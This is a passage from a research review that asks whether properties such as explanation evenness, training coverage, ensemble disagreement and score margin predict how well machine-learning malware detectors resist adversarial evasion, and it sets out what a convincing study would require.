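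Two examples in the paper show how weak the relation can be. The attack needed 31 added features both against Sec-SVM on an app from the FakeInstaller family, where E₂ was 66%, and against SVM-RBF on an app from the Plankton family, where E₂ was only 26%. Sec-SVM's explanation was less even for the Plankton app than for the FakeInstaller app, but the attack needed 39 added features.

Melis and colleagues also compared each classifier's average evenness with its detection rate under attack, and reported p-values mostly below 0.01. This comparison is closer to what a buyer needs, but it covers only five classifiers. Retraining a classifier on another random split of the same apps adds a data point but not a new kind of detector. With five independent detectors, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant even at the 5% level.

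### Variety in adversarial training

Another possible indicator is how many different modified files a detector trained on. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring this during training. Their measure, coverage, is the number of distinct malware versions used in training divided by the number of original files. Their features were 22,761 system functions that a Windows program might call, and the attacker could add functions but not remove them.

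They trained the same neural network in six ways and tested each version on 3,800 malicious and 3,800 benign files. Their evasion rates include malware that the network missed without an attack, so they are miss rates under attack. The last column averages the published rates over five attacks:

| Malware used in training | Coverage | False-positive rate | Miss rate, worst attack | Miss rate, average |
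| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified only | 1.0 | 8.2% | 99.7% | 88% |
| One feature added per step | 1.0 | 9.1% | 99.5% | 79% |
| An earlier method (Grosse and colleagues) | 1.6 | 4.3% | 69.3% | 41% |
| Gradient attack, fixed rounding | 2.6 | 9.6% | 99.2% | 32% |
| Several features added per step | 3.5 | 8.2% | 68.4% | 29% |
| Gradient attack, random rounding | 4.0 | 11.8% | 35.0% | 12% |

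Networks with higher coverage had lower average miss rates, without exception. Coverage predicted miss rates slightly less well on the worst attack, where the network with a coverage of 2.6 missed 99.2% and the one with 1.6 missed 69.3%. The network with the highest coverage also had the highest false-positive rate, so some of its resistance may come from flagging more files.

This is a promising result, but Al-Dujaili and colleagues introduced the measure after comparing the training methods, and they did not test it on models other than the ones that suggested it. Coverage is also a crude count. A program that calls 200 of the functions has 2²²⁵⁶¹ possible versions, so training on four covers almost none of them. Adding functions at random would produce many distinct versions, and so high coverage, but might do little to improve the network. Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge that coverage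 doesn't show where the modified files lie in relation to benign ones.

McFadden and colleagues (2026) found that training a detector on the more varied of two attacks protected it better, which supports the general idea that variety in training helps. But that protection almost disappeared when the attacker could make changes that the training had not anticipated, so variety among the anticipated changes did not predict resistance to new ones.

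### The shape of the loss surface

In ordinary machine learning, some researchers associate good performance on new data with a flat loss surface, where small changes to the model's parameters hardly affect its loss. Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five of the six networks above (*On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware*, 2018). They moved each network's parameters along two random directions and plotted the average loss at each point.

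When the plot included only the kind of modified malware that a network had trained on, flatness did not separate the three most robust networks. Judging flatness by eye can also be uncertain. The surface of the weakest hardened network has a small bump according to the main text but is flat according to a caption. Flatness matched robustness better when the plot included malware from all four attacks, but anyone who has run those attacks could measure robustness directly by counting the files that evade detection.

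They also drew a map that places similar files close together and shades each region by the network's estimate of how likely files there are to be benign. In the most robust network, about one modified file lay near the boundary between the two classes. The next two networks had about three and seven, and in the weakest hardened network the modified files had crossed to the benign side. Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues conclude that the position of the boundary is more closely associated with robustness than the shape of the loss surface is. This makes sense because an attacker moves files towards the boundary and can't change the model's parameters. However, they already knew how robust each network was when they examined the maps. In a fairer test, people would rank unfamiliar networks by robustness from the maps alone.

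### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble combines the votes of many models, and disagreement among them may be a sign that a file has been modified. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, tested this on PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files that uses a random forest. If v is the share of trees that vote "malicious", they define agreement as

A = 2 · |v − 0.5|

They call the verdict uncertain if agreement is below 50%, which means that between 25% and 75% of the trees voted "malicious".

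In one test, the attacker knew PDFrate's features, training data and type of model, a random forest. The forest classified 95 of 100 modified malicious files as benign at the usual threshold of half the votes. For 62 of these, the trees' votes were split enough to fall in the uncertain range, so only 33 passed as confidently benign. A different attack hid malicious content in harmless documents. Against a forest trained on the same data, an average of 67% of the files passed as confidently benign across three versions of that attack. In the most successful version, the malicious content sat in a compressed part of the file that PDFrate did not read, so the trees had no evidence of it and agreed that the files were benign.

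An operator who investigates every uncertain file in effect lowers the threshold from half the votes to a quarter. On about 99,700 benign documents from a real network, that would have raised the number of files to check from 243 to 1,651. The warning may still be useful, but a fair comparison would set the ordinary detector's threshold to produce the same number of alarms.

The same problem affects the test on Android malware from families missing from the training data. On average, the forest labeled 83% of each family malicious or uncertain, while Drebin flagged 51%. But the forest also gave one of those labels to 4.9% of benign apps, while Drebin's false-positive rate was about 1%.

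How well an ensemble flags modified files depends heavily on how it is built. A single SVM gave one set of modified PDF files an average probability of only 8.9% of being malicious. Smutz and Stavrou combined 100 SVMs. When each used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble rated 99 and 92 of 100 files malicious or uncertain in two versions of the attack. When each used 12.5%, those numbers fell to 5 and 1. Training each SVM on a random subset of the files did not help. The attack had targeted a single SVM, so these results don't show how the ensemble would do against an attacker who knew about it.

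Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that combining detectors adds little protection if they represent apps internally in similar ways, because a file that evades one will probably evade the rest. But different inputs alone do not predict whether a combination will hold up. *DMLDroid* (2025) tested Android detectors with an attack on the permissions and system messages that an app declares. A detector that relied on these had an F1 score of 8.7% under attack, while two detectors that used other features were largely unaffected. Combining the vulnerable detector with one of the unaffected ones gave an F1 score of 1.9% with one weighting method. Combining it with the other gave between 25% and 77%, depending on the method.

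### Score margin and evasion distance

The score margin takes negligible computation, so it would be an ideal indicator if it ranked files in the same order as their evasion distances. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model with this property margin-consistent. They proved that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every chosen distance, a cut-off on the margin can perfectly separate verdicts that can be changed within that distance from those that can't.

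In real models, margin and distance only approximately rank inputs in the same order. Across 32 image classifiers, nearly all of them adversarially trained, the Kendall correlation between the two ranged from 0.28 to 0.85. This correlation is the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so the margin ordered between 64% and about 93% of pairs correctly. For most of the models, the margin identified vulnerable images very well.

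A high correlation does not mean that a model is robust. On one dataset, the model with the third-highest accuracy under attack had a correlation of only 0.43, while the least robust model had 0.75. Margin consistency helps a developer find one model's weak verdicts. Ngnawé and colleagues also used it to estimate accuracy under attack by attacking only a small part of the test set, but they first had to attack many images to establish that the margin was reliable.

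Their attack changed pixels by small amounts. With malware, there is less reason to expect that apps with larger margins will need more changes to evade detection. Suppose a linear detector flags apps that score 0 or more. One app scores 1.2 and lacks a harmless-looking feature with a weight of −1.5, so adding that feature is enough to evade detection. Another app scores only 0.95, but it already has that feature, and every harmless-looking feature it lacks has a weight of −0.1. It needs ten additions, despite its smaller margin. If all the weights were the same size, as Sec-SVM's limits encourage, ranking apps by margin would agree with ranking them by the number of additions needed.

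Ngnawé and colleagues left deliberately crafted inputs mostly to future work. An analyst can't rely on a large margin if the attacker keeps modifying a file until it scores well below the threshold, as happened in the attack on the single SVM.

### Features that are hard to change

In *Quantifying the resilience of machine learning classifiers used for cyber security*, Katzir and Elovici (2018) propose a model robustness score based on the attacker's resources and the effort needed to manipulate each feature. They also propose two ways to select features. One keeps only those that an attacker can't realistically modify, and the other lets the designer trade accuracy for resilience. They tried these on detectors that record what a program does when it runs, and found ensembles more resilient than single models.

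People judge how hard each feature is to change, and the answer can differ between adding a feature and removing it. Demontis and colleagues trained a version of Sec-SVM on manifest features alone because an attacker can't remove them without limiting what the app does. This version had the same largest weight as the full Sec-SVM but detected considerably less unmodified malware. Manifest features are also among the easiest to add, and the attack in *DMLDroid* exploited features of this kind. A designer therefore has to consider additions and removals separately, as in monotonic detectors.

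The best evidence for choosing features that are hard to change comes from a 2025 experiment by Gimenez and colleagues, in which ordinary decision trees resisted attacks much better with 40 hand-picked features than with EMBER's features. The two sets also differ greatly in size, so the difficulty of changing the features may not explain all of the improvement.

When Demontis and colleagues let an attacker change many features to imitate benign apps, the malware's feature vectors became very similar to those of benign apps. No training method can separate two groups whose features are nearly the same, so the choice of features limits how robust any model can be. A particular model may still fall far short of that limit.

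### Accuracy without an attack

Detection results on unmodified files predict robustness poorly, although they are available for every detector. Al-Dujaili and colleagues' six networks had accuracies between 90.8% and 92.1%, but their miss rates under the worst attack ranged from 35% to nearly 100%. In EXE-Bench, MalConv matched the decision trees on unmodified files from the training period but was far less robust. Ponte and colleagues conclude that test performance alone is useless for judging robustness or stability over time.

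Some results suggest that detectors with higher accuracy in the absence of attacks hold up less well under attack. In the study of network intrusion detectors by Raj and colleagues, the ranking of the three models by accuracy reversed completely under the weakest attacks. However, a ranking of three models would reverse completely by chance one time in six, and the two neural networks swapped places again at a larger attack budget.

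In other data, by contrast, models that are more accurate without an attack also tend to be more accurate under attack. The correlation is about 0.87 across the 19 models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested on the smaller of their two sets of image categories. This doesn't mean that accuracy makes a model robust, because researchers had trained these models to resist attacks, and better methods or more data could have improved both figures. The sign of the correlation depends on which models a study includes. Adding a few ordinary networks, which can be very accurate and still fail on almost every attacked image, would weaken or reverse it.

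### Why prediction is hard

Similar problems have appeared in computer vision. Based on a survey of that field, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) reports that common robustness metrics poorly indicate real-world performance under attack. The thesis proposes another metric, TRASH, for predicting failures and rejecting vulnerable designs early.

The most robust detector can differ from one attack to another. Against the gradient attack with random rounding, Al-Dujaili and colleagues' network trained with fixed rounding missed 21% of malware, and the one trained with Grosse and colleagues' method missed 69%. Against Grosse and colleagues' attack, the first network missed 99% and the second missed 16%. An indicator that gives each network one number can't predict both rankings, even with better data, so it has to be defined for a particular kind of attack.

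Attackers can also adapt to an indicator. Melis and colleagues cite work on images in which small changes to the input altered the explanation almost arbitrarily but left the verdict about the same. An attacker could also look for a file that evades detection without causing disagreement in an ensemble. The second model in the PAD-SMA defence flagged almost every modified file until Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attack took that model into account.

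Developers can also make an indicator less reliable by training for it. Melis and colleagues suggest penalising uneven explanations during training. A model could then learn to spread its explanations evenly over the features an app has while still putting a large weight on a feature the app lacks. In a linear detector, limiting the weights is safer because it provably restricts how much any single feature change can alter the score.

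### What a convincing study would need

A convincing study would treat each detector as one observation and include many different types. It would need about 29 independent detectors to have an 80% chance of finding a true correlation of 0.5, and variants of the same network are not independent. Researchers may not need to train new detectors. Bostani and colleagues have already trained and attacked more than 1,000 Android detectors, and the 42 detectors from McFadden and colleagues cover seven types and three feature spaces. Calculating several indicators for these detectors would take far less compute than repeating the attacks.

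Researchers should choose the indicator and its formula using some types of detector before predicting the results for others. They should set every detector to the same false-positive rate and attack the same malware with several methods, including at least one designed to defeat the indicator. The modified files must still work. To find out whether a property causes robustness, researchers would have to change only that property. *More Is Never Less* (2026) does this for monotonic Android detectors, changing only how the detector represents the features.

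The indicator should also predict a detector's evasion rate more accurately than a short attack can measure it. Attacking 100 detected files gives an evasion rate with a 95% margin of error of at most about ten percentage points, which is often precise enough to reject a weak detector. A less accurate indicator would be useful only where even 100 attacks are impractical.
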